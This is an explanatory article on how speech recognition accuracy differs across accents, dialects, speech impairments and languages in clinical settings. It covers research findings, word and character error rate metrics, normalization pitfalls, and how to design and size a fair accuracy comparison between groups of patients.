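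Metzger and colleagues suspect that developers miss such setbacks because they rarely test for them. Of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports, only 12 used recordings chosen to include different accents. Canary Qwen ranked above Whisper Large v3 on the Open ASR Leaderboard's short clips in March. But when Nkore speakers read *The Little Prince*, it transcribed "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say", and its WER was 10.1 points higher than the older Whisper Large v2's.

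An update to the speech recognition engine can lower the overall word error rate and still make the product worse for some patients, so a clinic should keep a few recordings of each accent common at the clinic and run them again whenever the vendor changes the engine.

### Dropped consonants and missing verbs

Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, looked for causes in particular features of speech. They took 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers from all eight parts of CORAAL and studied two features:

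- Speakers often drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tes". Speakers of many other kinds of English do this too.
- Speakers can leave out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". This follows a rule: it happens only where standard English would allow a contraction such as "she's".

When a patient drops the final consonant of "stopped", the word sounds close to "stop", so a past decision could appear in the transcript as a present one.

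The two features had very different effects. A dropped consonant mostly harmed the word it belonged to, and raised the WER of the whole utterance by 3.2 points at most. For most systems, even that effect disappeared in stricter analyses. A missing "is" or "are" raised the WER by about 10 to 14 points in every system:

| System | WER on all utterances | Increase with "is" or "are" missing |
|---|---|---|
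| Whisper tiny.en | 28.5% | 11.7 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1% | 13.0 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9% | 11.1 points |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours of training | 55.3% | 13.6 points |
| Kaldi, 250 hours of training | 56.4% | 9.7 points |

Mojarad and Tang found that when an utterance contained both features, their effects roughly added up, though the data can't rule out a moderate interaction between them.

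A missing verb may reduce accuracy so much because a decoder trained mostly on standard English favours transcripts that have a verb there. It may insert one, or get a neighbouring word wrong to make the sentence fit standard grammar. An inserted verb is usually harmless. If a patient says "they almost alike" and the system writes "they are almost alike", the WER is 33% but the meaning is unchanged.

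Mojarad and Tang didn't check what the systems wrote where the verb was missing, so such harmless corrections may account for some of the 10 to 14 points. They don't account for all of them, because the systems were also more likely to get another word in the utterance wrong when a verb was missing.

This result is compatible with the 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which attributed errors to sound rather than grammar. Mojarad and Tang measured the effect of a feature when it occurs, not how many errors it causes overall. The passages that Koenecke and colleagues examined contained an average of 3.5 pronunciation features but only 0.5 grammatical ones, so a missing verb can cause more errors each time it occurs and still cause fewer in total.

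### Why larger models didn't remove the effect

The table includes two pairs of related systems. The large wav2vec 2.0 model has over three times as many parameters as the base model, and its overall WER was 5.8 points lower. But a missing "is" or "are" raised WER by 13.0 points for the large model, compared with 11.1 for the base model. Giving Kaldi ten times as much training data lowered its WER by 1.1 points, while the effect of a missing verb rose from 9.7 to 13.6 points. Mojarad and Tang didn't test whether these increases in the effect were statistically reliable, so we can safely conclude only that it didn't shrink.

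A likely reason is that a larger model can learn more from the same training data, but that data contains little African American English. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open text collections for training language models.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, added a separate language model to wav2vec 2.0, which lowered the number of misrecognized words in their analysis from 12,734 to 8,283. Dropped consonants raised the WER by about three points both with and without the language model. The language model was trained on transcripts of the same interviews, so the overall improvement is probably larger than a clinic would see.

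The 2026 experiment tested only the smallest version of Whisper and none of the newer systems built around an LLM. The provenance objection also applies, because CORAAL's recordings date from 1966 to 2019 and the analysis didn't adjust for the recording site. The labels for dropped consonants are unreliable too. Two people who checked a sample agreed on only 60% of the words, and mislabelled words would tend to hide a real effect.

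### How the average can fall while the ratio rises

Here are four invented systems tested on two groups of equal size:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 20% | 36% | 28% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| New system A | 10% | 18% | 14% | 8 points | 1.8 |
| New system B | 5% | 15% | 10% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| New system C | 12% | 18% | 15% | 6 points | 1.5 |

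System A halves everyone's errors, so the difference halves and the ratio stays the same. System B has the lowest average, but its ratio is much worse than the old system's, because group 1 keeps a quarter of its errors and group 2 keeps over 40%:

new ratio = old ratio × (share of errors group 2 keeps / share of errors group 1 keeps) = 1.8 × (0.417 / 0.25) = 3.0

The ratio rises whenever group 1's errors fall by a larger percentage than group 2's, even if group 2 gains more in percentage points.

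The commercial systems in Washington State show the same pattern. Apple's WER was 14% for Caucasian speakers and 24% for ChicanX speakers, and Amazon's was 7% and 13%. Amazon's gap is smaller in percentage points (6 versus 10) but larger as a ratio (1.9 versus 1.7). Mojarad and Tang also cite a 2025 study by Roll and Graham in which the relative gap for second-language speakers widened as models became larger and more accurate.

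The average WER can fall while one group's WER rises. Suppose nine in ten patients belong to group 1 and the rest to group 2. If group 1's WER drops from 20% to 10% while group 2's rises from 36% to 40%, the average still falls from 21.6% to 13.0%.

For a clinic choosing a product, the most important figure is the WER for the group the system serves worst. System B is the best choice in the table despite its ratio, because it makes the fewest errors for both groups. The difference in WER shows how many extra errors clinicians have to catch in group 2's transcripts, and the ratio shows whether both groups have benefited equally from the improvement.

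### National and second-language accents

*Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition* (DiChristofano and colleagues, first released in 2022) is the broadest survey of national accents. It uses the Speech Accent Archive, in which more than 2,700 people born in 171 countries read the same paragraph aloud. Commercial systems from Google, Amazon and Microsoft made more errors on speech from people who had learned English as a second language. According to Mojarad and Tang, accuracy was also related to the geopolitical standing of the speaker's country of birth, even after adjustment for linguistic factors.

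Speech recognition can also be less accurate for native English speakers from outside North America. Graham and Roll found in 2024 that Whisper was more accurate on North American accents than on British and Australian ones. In a 2025 study of Newcastle English, local pronunciation accounted for most of the errors, and local words and grammar for some of the others. An American test result therefore may not apply to a British hospital's patients.

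Recognition accuracy for second-language speakers depends on their proficiency as well as their first language. *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR* (2025) tested five versions of a system on learners from level A2 (elementary) to C1 (advanced). Every version made the most errors on A2 speakers and fewer at each higher level. This is a problem in medicine because the patients with the worst transcripts are also the least able to spot a mistake in an English note.

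Accuracy is harder to predict from a patient's first language. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found that every model it examined internally represents second-language speech differently from native speech. But *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) found no strong evidence of a link between WER and how much a speaker's first language differs from English, so a clinic has to test accuracy on the accents spoken there.

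African accents are one example of how little medical evidence there is. AfriSpeech-200, released in 2023, contains 200 hours of clinical and general English in 120 African accents from 13 countries, which makes it more relevant to a hospital than most collections of accented speech. Because it is public, models may have been trained on it, so a good score needs checking on new recordings. The Nkore results show why this check is worthwhile, although those speakers were students reading short everyday sentences. The Open ASR Leaderboard's private test sets can't provide the check because they include no African accents.

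### Training on the missing speech

Training on recordings of a dialect improves accuracy for its speakers more predictably than waiting for larger models. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used software to find African American English in a large supply of audio, then trained an existing recognizer on it. The WER for those speakers fell by a relative 7.7%, and the relative gap between them and speakers of mainstream American English fell by 38.9%.

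Similar methods work for second-language speech. In the proficiency study, extra training and artificially varied recordings lowered the WER from 10.2% to 7.2%. In *Towards Fair ASR*, training that penalized unequal results improved the average across accents more than ordinary training did, though Urdu and Indian accents remained difficult for one of the models. A vendor that claims to have addressed accents should be able to name the ones it added and give the WER for each before and after the change.

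Without such training, speakers have to adapt to the system. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented American dialects who regularly used voice technology. Most said they constantly had to adjust their speech to make it work, for example by exaggerating their pronunciation or switching to a more standard dialect. A patient talking to a telephone agent can tell when to adjust, because the agent asks again or gives an odd reply when it has misunderstood. An ambient scribe gives no such signal, so the patient keeps talking normally and the errors go into the draft.

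## Comparing accuracy between groups of patients

Most of the evidence on accents and dialects comes from people reading aloud or talking to an interviewer. The main study of patients, *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori and colleagues, December 2024), compared Black and white patients talking with nurses at home in New York. Two Amazon systems made far more errors for the Black patients, but the comparison included only ten people.

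### Black and white patients in home care

The team recorded 47 patients of VNS Health, a non-profit home care agency. Of these, 16 were Black and 19 were white. The patient and the nurse each wore a wireless microphone that recorded to a separate channel. For scoring, the team chose ten long recordings with a talkative patient and little background noise, five from each group. They contain 860 patient utterances, 475 by Black patients and 385 by white patients. The abstract's figure of 35 patients counts all the Black and white patients the team recruited, including those whose recordings it did not score.

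Outside transcription services had a WER of 14%, which the team considered too high for a reference transcript. Two research assistants with home care experience therefore transcribed everything, and a third person checked 30% of their work.

| System | Black patients, median WER | White patients, median WER | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Transcribe | 50% | 33% | 17 points | 0.016 |
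| Amazon Transcribe Medical | 54% | 37% | 17 points | 0.0012 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 75% | 72% | 3 points | 0.66 |

The team dropped a fourth system, wav2vec 2.0, because its median WER was 91%.

Whisper was much less accurate than Amazon's systems for both groups, so its small gap doesn't make it the better choice. Its WER is also surprisingly high for quiet recordings made with clip-on microphones. Whisper doesn't label speakers, so the team added a diarization tool and scored only the patients' words. Some of the errors probably come from that step. Diarization affected Amazon's scores too. Amazon's general system had an average WER of 86% on utterances of under five words and 37% on those of more than 11. Zolnoori and colleagues attribute this mainly to words that the system transcribed correctly but assigned to the wrong speaker.

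### Which words failed

The patients used 21 medical names, such as "Tylenol" and "Xanax". Amazon's general system got 13 of them wrong, and its medical system got 10 wrong. The medical system did worse on 52 other names, such as "Pennsylvania", making 33 errors to the general system's 28. Both systems also handled fillers and repeated words badly.

The systems made more errors on fillers for Black patients, but more errors on both kinds of name for white patients. There were so few names that the difference in name errors could easily be due to chance. Still, a group with a higher WER doesn't necessarily have more errors on drug names.

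The team also used software to count words by category. Amazon's general system produced too few negations, such as "no" and "not", mainly for Black patients, while the medical system tended to produce too many. These totals don't show which statements changed meaning, but a missing "not" could do more harm than many of the errors that make up the 17-point gap.

### What the design can and cannot separate

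All the patients wore the same kind of microphone, and the team chose quiet recordings. This makes differences in recording quality a less likely explanation for the gap than in Koenecke and colleagues' 2020 study of interviews. Utterances averaged about 13 words in both groups, so a difference in average length doesn't explain the gap.

The study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups, because nobody measured how much African American English each patient used. Two patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which causes breathlessness, and one had cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke. With only five patients in each group, one or two people with impaired speech could noticeably shift the result. The patients also talked about different things.

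The p-values make the result look more certain than it is, because the test treated utterances by the same person as independent. There are 252 ways to divide ten people into two groups of five, so even if every Black patient had a higher WER than every white patient, an exact rank test on the ten patients could not give a two-sided p-value below 2/252, or about 0.008. The study reports a p-value of 0.0012 for Amazon's medical system. The direction of the gap agrees with earlier research and is probably right, but 17 points is a very rough estimate of its size.

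### Clinical studies since then

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a larger group of Black and white patients. Alabbad and Alhoshan found that the 19 healthcare studies they reviewed rarely tested equity systematically. According to *Beyond Time Saved* (2026), most published evaluations of ambient scribes have examined mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward encounters.

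Two later studies show that other factors can easily be mistaken for a difference between groups of patients. Yu and colleagues, who work with the same home care agency, tested Amazon's general system on 4,002 utterances. The WER was 26% in visits by clinicians and 19% in phone calls with research assistants, although the audio was similarly clear. The visits contained more short utterances. If one group of patients had mostly visits and another had mostly calls, a gap of up to seven points could appear even if their speech were equally easy to recognize.

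Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, tested systems on 162 interviews at an Indian psychiatric hospital. One result concerns patients' education, using a system from the Indian company Sarvam:

| Interviews | No degree | Degree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.2% | 37.6% | 5.6 points |
| Hindi | 39.4% | 37.1% | 2.3 points |
| English | 31.9% | 32.8% | −0.9 points |
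| Kannada | 54.3% | 48.9% | 5.4 points |

Patients with degrees gave about two-thirds of the English interviews but a quarter or fewer of those in other languages, and the system was most accurate in English. Part of the overall accuracy gap between patients with and without degrees therefore comes from language, not education. Comparing patients within each language removes that part.

### Slurred speech, aphasia and dementia

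For people with dysarthria, accuracy depends heavily on severity. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial systems on eight people with cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles:

| Severity | Speakers | WER, best system | WER, worst system |
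|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

Even within the severe group, the average across systems was 49% for one speaker and 78% for another. The speakers wore head-mounted microphones, and the test left out utterances of fewer than three words, so a clinic could see worse results. Developers may also have trained their systems on the recordings, which are public.

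Training on similar speakers greatly improves accuracy. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with recordings of 524 people with speech disabilities, most of whom had Parkinson's disease. On the final test, Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 17.8% without further training. The winning team trained an NVIDIA model on other speakers from the project and reached 8.1%. The newer Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 22.8%, so an update can reduce accuracy for these patients, as it can for people with particular accents. The scoring was lenient because it used whichever of two references, with or without hesitations, gave the better result.

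Aphasia affects the choice and order of words as well as their sound. *AphaVoice* (2026) cites earlier research in which WERs for people with aphasia ranged from 20% to 60%, with a mean of 38%. People with aphasia also pause for longer, which makes hallucinated text in the transcript more likely.

Dementia seems to affect accuracy more than age does, at least among older people. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Whisper's smaller models on 83 older Americans reading the same voice commands. The WER was about 14 points higher for people with dementia, after adjusting for age, sex, race and education. Neither mild cognitive impairment nor age made a significant difference. Loudness, voice quality and pauses all predicted accuracy. *Beyond word error rate*, a comparison of eight systems, also found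 poorer results for people with dementia on every measure.

### When the errors hide a symptom

In psychiatry, the way a patient speaks can be part of the diagnosis. Just, Elvevåg and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond word error rate to evaluate automatic speech recognition*, studied 50 speech samples from people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders and found WERs from 31% to 58%. The WER varied with country of birth and with the severity of positive symptoms, such as delusions and disordered thinking. Kumar and colleagues report that it was higher for people born outside Germany.

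The system output also had fewer sentences than the manual transcripts and scored higher on similarity of meaning, and language measures calculated from it were less closely related to the patients' symptom scores. These differences matter for diagnosis because the software may be making disordered speech look more coherent than it was. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) likewise found that WER rose with the severity of thought disorder as rated by clinicians, even with WhisperX, which made fewer errors than basic Whisper.

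Newer results can be much better. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* reports an average WER of 9.4% over six interviews, including 9% for a patient with schizophrenia. But when one patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards in a test of concentration, the transcript contained only three of the five letters, so a psychiatrist reading it could conclude that the patient had failed.

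### Running a comparison in a clinic

1. Choose the groups before seeing any results. Use characteristics that directly affect speech, such as first language, dialect or the severity of dysarthria. Race or a diagnosis alone is a rough substitute.
2. Record every group in the same rooms with the same microphones, and spread clinicians and types of visit evenly across the groups.
3. Ask each patient to read or repeat the same short list of drug names, doses and yes-or-no answers. Everyone then says the same words, so differences in topic can't affect that part of the test.
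4. Use transcribers who know the patients' dialects, and have the same people transcribe every group.
5. Calculate one WER per patient by pooling that patient's errors and words. Count words assigned to the wrong speaker separately.
6. Compare the groups on WER, then on medical terms and on words such as "no" and "not".

If each patient has several recordings, a mixed-effects model can separate the effect of the group from differences between individuals. Cohn and colleagues used this kind of model. In a simple version, the WER of patient i in recording j is:

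WERᵢⱼ = a + b × groupᵢ + c × noiseᵢⱼ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

The variable group is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second, so b is the gap between them. The term c adjusts for background noise, uᵢ is how far this patient differs from others in the same group, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining variation. Without uᵢ, the model would treat 100 recordings of one person as if they came from 100 people. With only one recording per patient, uᵢ and eᵢⱼ can't be separated, and comparing the patients' WERs directly is enough. Bootstrap intervals also work if each draw selects whole patients, with all their recordings.

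A statistical model can't correct for noise if all the patients from one group were recorded in the noisy clinic. The unadjusted gap between groups is also worth reporting. If older patients get worse transcripts because they visit a noisier department, adjusting for noise helps to explain the gap, but their transcripts are still worse.

### How many patients

Suppose the average WER is 12% in one group and 18% in the other, and individual patients' WERs have a standard deviation (SD) of 8 points within each group. With n patients per group, the 95% margin of error on the gap is:

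margin = t × SD × √(2/n)

The value of t comes from a standard table and is close to 2 unless the groups are very small. With 20 patients per group, the margin is 2.02 × 8 × √(2/20) = 5.1 points.

| Patients per group | Margin | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±11.7 points | −5.7 to 17.7 points |
| 10 | ±7.5 points | −1.5 to 13.5 points |
| 20 | ±5.1 points | 0.9 to 11.1 points |
| 40 | ±3.6 points | 2.4 to 9.6 points |
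| 80 | ±2.5 points | 3.5 to 8.5 points |

With ten patients per group, the interval includes both zero and a gap of 13 points. A vendor who finds "no significant difference" in a test of this size hasn't shown that the product works equally well for both groups.

Twenty patients per group is barely enough. If the true gap between groups is 6 points, a test of that size will miss it about a third of the time, because the result depends on which patients happen to take part. With 29 per group, the test will miss the gap about a fifth of the time.

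An SD of 8 may also be too low. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, Whisper large-v2's WER had an SD of 19 points among speakers with Parkinson's disease. With that SD, a margin of 5.1 points would require about 110 patients per group.

Recording each patient more often helps only up to a point:

SD of patients' averages = √(SD between patients² + SD within patients² / recordings per patient)

If accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points between patients and 10 points between recordings of the same patient, the standard deviation of patients' average accuracy is 12.8 points with one recording each, 9.4 with four and 8.6 with ten. More recordings per patient can't reduce it below 8, so after a few recordings each, it is better to recruit more patients.

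Comparing accuracy on medical names takes even more data. The ten home care patients used about two medical names each. At that rate, a group of 20 patients would supply only about 40 names, and with an error rate near 20%, the margin of error on the difference between two such groups would be at least 17 percentage points. If each patient also reads 30 drug names aloud, each group supplies 600 more names, which should be scored separately.

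### Combining sex, dialect and illness

A system can work well on average for women and for dialect speakers but badly for women who speak the dialect. Whether men or women have worse results varies between studies and languages. In the 2020 interviews, Black men had the highest error rates, but Liang and Wassink cite a later study by Harris and colleagues in which women who spoke minority dialects had the worst results. In the Indian interviews, Sarvam's system did worse for women than for men in Hindi (56% against 47%) but slightly better for women in English (44% against 47%).

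Comparing combinations of characteristics, such as dialect and sex, takes more patients than comparing one characteristic with the same precision. Suppose a sample of 40 patients has ten men and ten women in each of two dialect groups, with the same SD of 8. The margin of error is 5.1 points for the gap between dialects, but 10.3 points for the difference between that gap in women and in men. Halving the larger margin would take four times as many patients. A clinic should therefore choose one or two combinations in advance and treat results for any others as hints to test later.

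### The privacy cost

Comparing accuracy between groups requires personal information that a hospital might otherwise never attach to a recording. A voice alone can identify someone, and adding their country of birth, ethnic group and diagnosis makes them easier to identify. The risk of identification is greatest for patients in the smallest groups, which are often the groups a clinic knows least about.

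Researchers and clinics can limit the risk. Cohn and colleagues used versions of Whisper that run on a laptop, so the audio doesn't have to go to an outside company. Zheng and colleagues kept their test recordings on a private server and had the competing teams submit their models. A clinic can keep the demographic answers in a separate file, linked to the audio by a code, and avoid publishing results for groups of only a few people. But keeping data private prevents outsiders from checking the work. Zolnoori and colleagues, for example, published their code but couldn't share their recordings.

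In Liang and Wassink's survey, 76% of participants said they would give voice samples to improve recognition of their dialect, though only 62% of those in Atlanta did. Patients may feel less free to refuse someone who is treating them, so someone else should ask, and refusing must not affect their care.

### What people report about being misheard

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African Americans to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. The team chose people who had already experienced errors that they attributed to the way they spoke, so the study can't show how common such experiences are. Errors left 77% frustrated and 36% anxious, and 93% had changed the way they talked to get better results. Five of the 30 blamed their own speech for the errors.

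Liang and Wassink found similar reactions among their 215 participants. More than half reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion as a problem with the technology, and 27% felt self-conscious about their speech. One wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language". When a system failed to understand them, 83% repeated themselves and half stopped using it.

Neither study involved patients, but both suggest how a clinical test could miss part of the problem. People who expect speech recognition to get their words wrong may speak in a more standard way when they know it is in use, which would make the measured gap too small. After the test, the clinic can ask patients whether they changed how they spoke. People who give up on a telephone agent leave short recordings or none, so the worst calls hardly count towards the WER. The clinic should also compare how many patients in each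 group hang up, repeat an answer or ask for a person.

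## Testing other languages and mixed-language consultations

A product's WERs in two languages don't show which language it transcribes better, because WER divides errors by the number of words, and languages differ in what counts as a word.

### Long words and missing spaces

In German, "lower abdominal pain" is one word, "Unterbauchschmerzen". If a system writes "Unterbauch Schmerzen", every letter is right, but the scorer counts one substitution and one insertion against one reference word, which gives a WER of 200%. Grammatical endings have a similar effect. *Language Complexity and Speech Recognition Accuracy* (2024) gives an example from Tatar, a relative of Turkish, in which one word corresponds to seven in English.

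Longer words also have more characters to get wrong. If a system gets each character wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that a word of n characters contains an error is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 10% for five characters and 22% for twelve. Real errors cluster, so the effect is usually smaller, but a language with long words will still tend to have a higher WER for the same quality of recognition.

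Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so a WER for them depends partly on the software that divides the text.

### Character error rate

The character error rate (CER) uses the same formula as WER but counts characters instead of words.

Thennal D K, Gopinath and colleagues (2024), in *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation*, give a sentence in Kannada, a language of southern India, that has two correct spellings. It means "where are they?", and the second spelling joins the last two words:

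| | Text | In Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | ಅವರು ಎಲ್ಲಿ ಇದ್ದಾರೆ | avaru elli iddāre |
| Output | ಅವರು ಎಲ್ಲಿದ್ದಾರೆ | avaru elliddāre |

The output has one substitution and one deletion against three reference words, so the WER is 66.7%. The reference has 18 characters, counting spaces and vowel signs, and the output lacks one space and one letter, so the CER is 2/18, or 11.1%. An ideal score would be zero, since the system made no mistake.

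CER also agrees slightly better with human judgement than WER does. Thennal D K and colleagues had 20 people per language rate four systems' transcripts of 50 everyday, non-medical sentences. The correlation between human and automatic rankings was 0.75 for CER and 0.70 for WER in English, 0.51 and 0.47 in Malayalam, and 0.46 and 0.41 in Arabic.

In medicine, a low CER can be misleading. If a German patient says "kein Fieber" (no fever) and the system writes "ein Fieber" (a fever), the WER is 50% but the CER is only 9%, because only one letter is missing. CER can also hide errors in tone, which distinguishes words in many African and Asian languages. In tests on Yoruba and Uneme, two Nigerian languages, *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (2026) found more errors in tone than in consonants or vowels.

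CER isn't comparable across all languages either, since a Chinese character can be a whole word, unlike a German letter. Testers should report both WER and CER and use them to compare systems within one language.

### How normalization can delete vowels

In Hindi, Tamil and many other Indian languages, most vowels inside a word are written as signs attached to a consonant. Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, classifies these signs as marks. Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024), in *What is lost in Normalization?*, show that the basic text normalization routine in Whisper's package, meant for every language except English, replaces all marks with spaces. Finnish keeps its "ä" because the routine first merges the letter and its dots into one character.

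The Hindi word for "example", उदाहरण (udāharaṇ), becomes two fragments, उद and हरण. Different words can also become identical. "Pitā" (पिता, father) and "pītā" (पीता, drinks) differ in one vowel sign, and the routine reduces both to the same two consonants. A system could confuse them in a patient's alcohol history without raising its WER.

Manohar and colleagues measured how many percentage points the routine took off the WER of a small Whisper model, and of versions trained further on each language:

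| Language | Original model | Model trained further |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Finnish | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Hindi | 21.9 | 10.7 |
| Tamil | 41.5 | 21.3 |
| Malayalam | 152.2 | 34.1 |

Part of each reduction is legitimate, because the routine also removes punctuation. The much larger reductions for the Indian languages come mostly from deleting vowels and from splitting words, which increases the number of words in the reference. Meta and AssemblyAI used the same routine for some of their published results, so a buyer should ask how a vendor normalized the text before calculating any WER for an Indian language.

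Whisper's basic normalization routine preserves vowels in European languages but doesn't convert numbers. If a German reference has "fünfhundert Milligramm" and the output has "500 mg", a correct dose counts as two errors in two words. Kacprzak and Fraś point out that NVIDIA's multilingual evaluations also rely on Whisper's normalization.

### One term, two scripts

Doctors in many countries use English medical terms, and a transcriber can write them in English or in the local script. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Multiple Scripts Matter*, tested how much this choice affects scores in Korean. They translated 316 consultations from English collections, had a synthetic voice read them, and marked both spellings of each medical term, such as "brace" and "브레이스", as correct.

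| System | WER, one spelling accepted | WER, either accepted | CER, one spelling accepted | CER, either accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.3% | 15.8% | 24.2% | 4.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 32.4% | 23.0% | 26.7% | 8.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 36.6% | 27.9% | 29.7% | 13.2% |

The systems rank in the same order under both scoring methods, but strict scoring understates Gemini's lead. Whisper large-v3 makes 1.3 times as many word errors as Gemini under strict scoring and 1.8 times as many when either spelling is accepted. The test used synthetic speech, which is too clean for these error rates to predict accuracy in a Korean clinic.

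Accepting two scripts doesn't always lower a high WER by much. *SN-WER* (2026) reports that Whisper had a WER of 113% on Odia, an Indian language, partly because it wrote some words in Latin letters. Converting everything to one script lowered the WER only to 102%, so most of the errors were real. A tester can detect output in the wrong script without a reference transcript by checking which script the characters belong to. *Script collapse in multilingual ASR* (2026) runs this check on the raw output, because normalization can change the characters.

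### Why the multilingual leaderboard looks easier than English

ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 led the Open ASR Leaderboard's multilingual track in March 2026 with an average WER of 2.67%, compared with 5.83% on the short English track. Easier recordings probably explain at least part of the gap. All three multilingual datasets consist of people reading aloud (audiobooks, Wikipedia sentences and other prepared sentences), while the English track also includes meetings and earnings calls.

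These are some of the results that Srivastav and colleagues report:

| System | German | French | Italian | Spanish | Portuguese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 2.3% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Mistral Voxtral Small 24B | 3.0% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Cohere Transcribe | 3.8% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
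| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 4.3% | 6.4% | 4.7% | 3.7% | 5.0% | 4.8% |

A clinic can learn more from the column for its own language than from the average. Cohere's model ranks below Voxtral on average but is more accurate in Italian and Spanish. Comparing scores across languages is less useful, partly because the German score leaves out the audiobooks that the other four include.

### Psychiatric interviews in three Indian languages

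The 162 psychiatric interviews that Kumar and colleagues used to compare patients by education come from a wider audit of eight systems, published in December 2025. Staff recorded the interviews on Android phones in busy wards and outpatient rooms, and the median length was 33 minutes. Fifty-four interviews were in English, 58 in Hindi and 50 in Kannada, and they involved 110 patients and seven clinicians. Psychiatrists transcribed the interviews that didn't already have a transcript.

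| System | English | Hindi | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 18.5% | 35.0% |
| Sarvam | 34.3% | 39.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 3n | 40.2% | 48.1% | 90.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 46.8% | 71.7% | 98.6% |
| Meta Omnilingual | 58.6% | 44.4% | 77.2% |
| Google speech-to-text | 74.6% | 85.6% | 94.9% |
| Vaani Whisper | not tested | 43.6% | 75.4% |
| IndicWhisper | not tested | 70.3% | 97.1% |

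The choice of system matters more here than the language. Gemini's WER in Kannada, its worst language, is lower than Whisper's in English. Extra training also lowers WER. Vaani Whisper, a set of Whisper models trained on more than 700 hours of Indian speech, has a Hindi WER 28 points lower than Whisper large-v3's.

The very high error rates come mainly from missing text. Google's system left out a median of 84% of the words in Kannada and 76% in Hindi. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the system couldn't recognize complex consonant combinations. But losses that large look more like the system skipped whole passages, which could also result from how the software handled half-hour recordings.

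Kannada had the highest WER in every system, but some of the difference may come from how WER is calculated. In stretches of 100 words, the Kannada interviews contained a median of 69 different words and the English interviews 61, as expected for a language that adds endings to its words. CER would help show whether the high WER comes from long words or poor recognition, but the results tables give only WER. The team also doesn't describe a step for matching English words that are written in one script in the reference and another in the output.

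Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Sarvam's WER in English is 34.3%, but its median insertion rate alone is 36.9%. Every insertion counts towards the WER, so the two figures must be different kinds of average or cover different recordings.

The comparisons between groups are the weakest part of the audit. Nearly all of them use only Sarvam, the most accurate system that also gave a time for each word. Its median WER was 57% for patients and 50% for clinicians, but the clinician figure depends on only seven people. Gemini, the system a hospital would be most likely to choose from the table, doesn't appear in these comparisons. The audit also reports a WER of 61% for English-speaking patients from western India, based on one recording, and suggests that these patients use many abbreviations.

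### Acted consultations in German

A month later, Schuster and colleagues published a benchmark of 29 models on German consultations, and the best had a WER of 2.99%. The test consists of four simulated consultations from YouTube. One has a doctor with a foreign accent, and another has a patient with a strong regional dialect and unclear pronunciation. The team included several English-only models as controls that were bound to fail.

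| System | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI Universal | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Voxtral Small | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| Voxtral Mini | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Deepgram Nova-2 | 14.3% | 7.4% |
| WhisperX base | 21.5% | 10.3% |

Whisper has a lower WER than Deepgram but a higher CER, so the choice of measure can change a ranking in German too. Four recordings are too few to choose between the two models on either measure. The recordings are also public, so any of these models may have been trained on them.

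No single experiment shows how much of the difference between 3% in Germany and 35% in Kannada comes from language. Whisper large-v3 took part in both tests and in the leaderboard, which allows a rough comparison:

| Recordings | WER, Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|
| German, sentences read aloud | 4.3% |
| German, acted consultations | 12.6% |
| Indian English, real interviews | 46.8% |
| Hindi, real interviews | 71.7% |
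| Kannada, real interviews | 98.6% |

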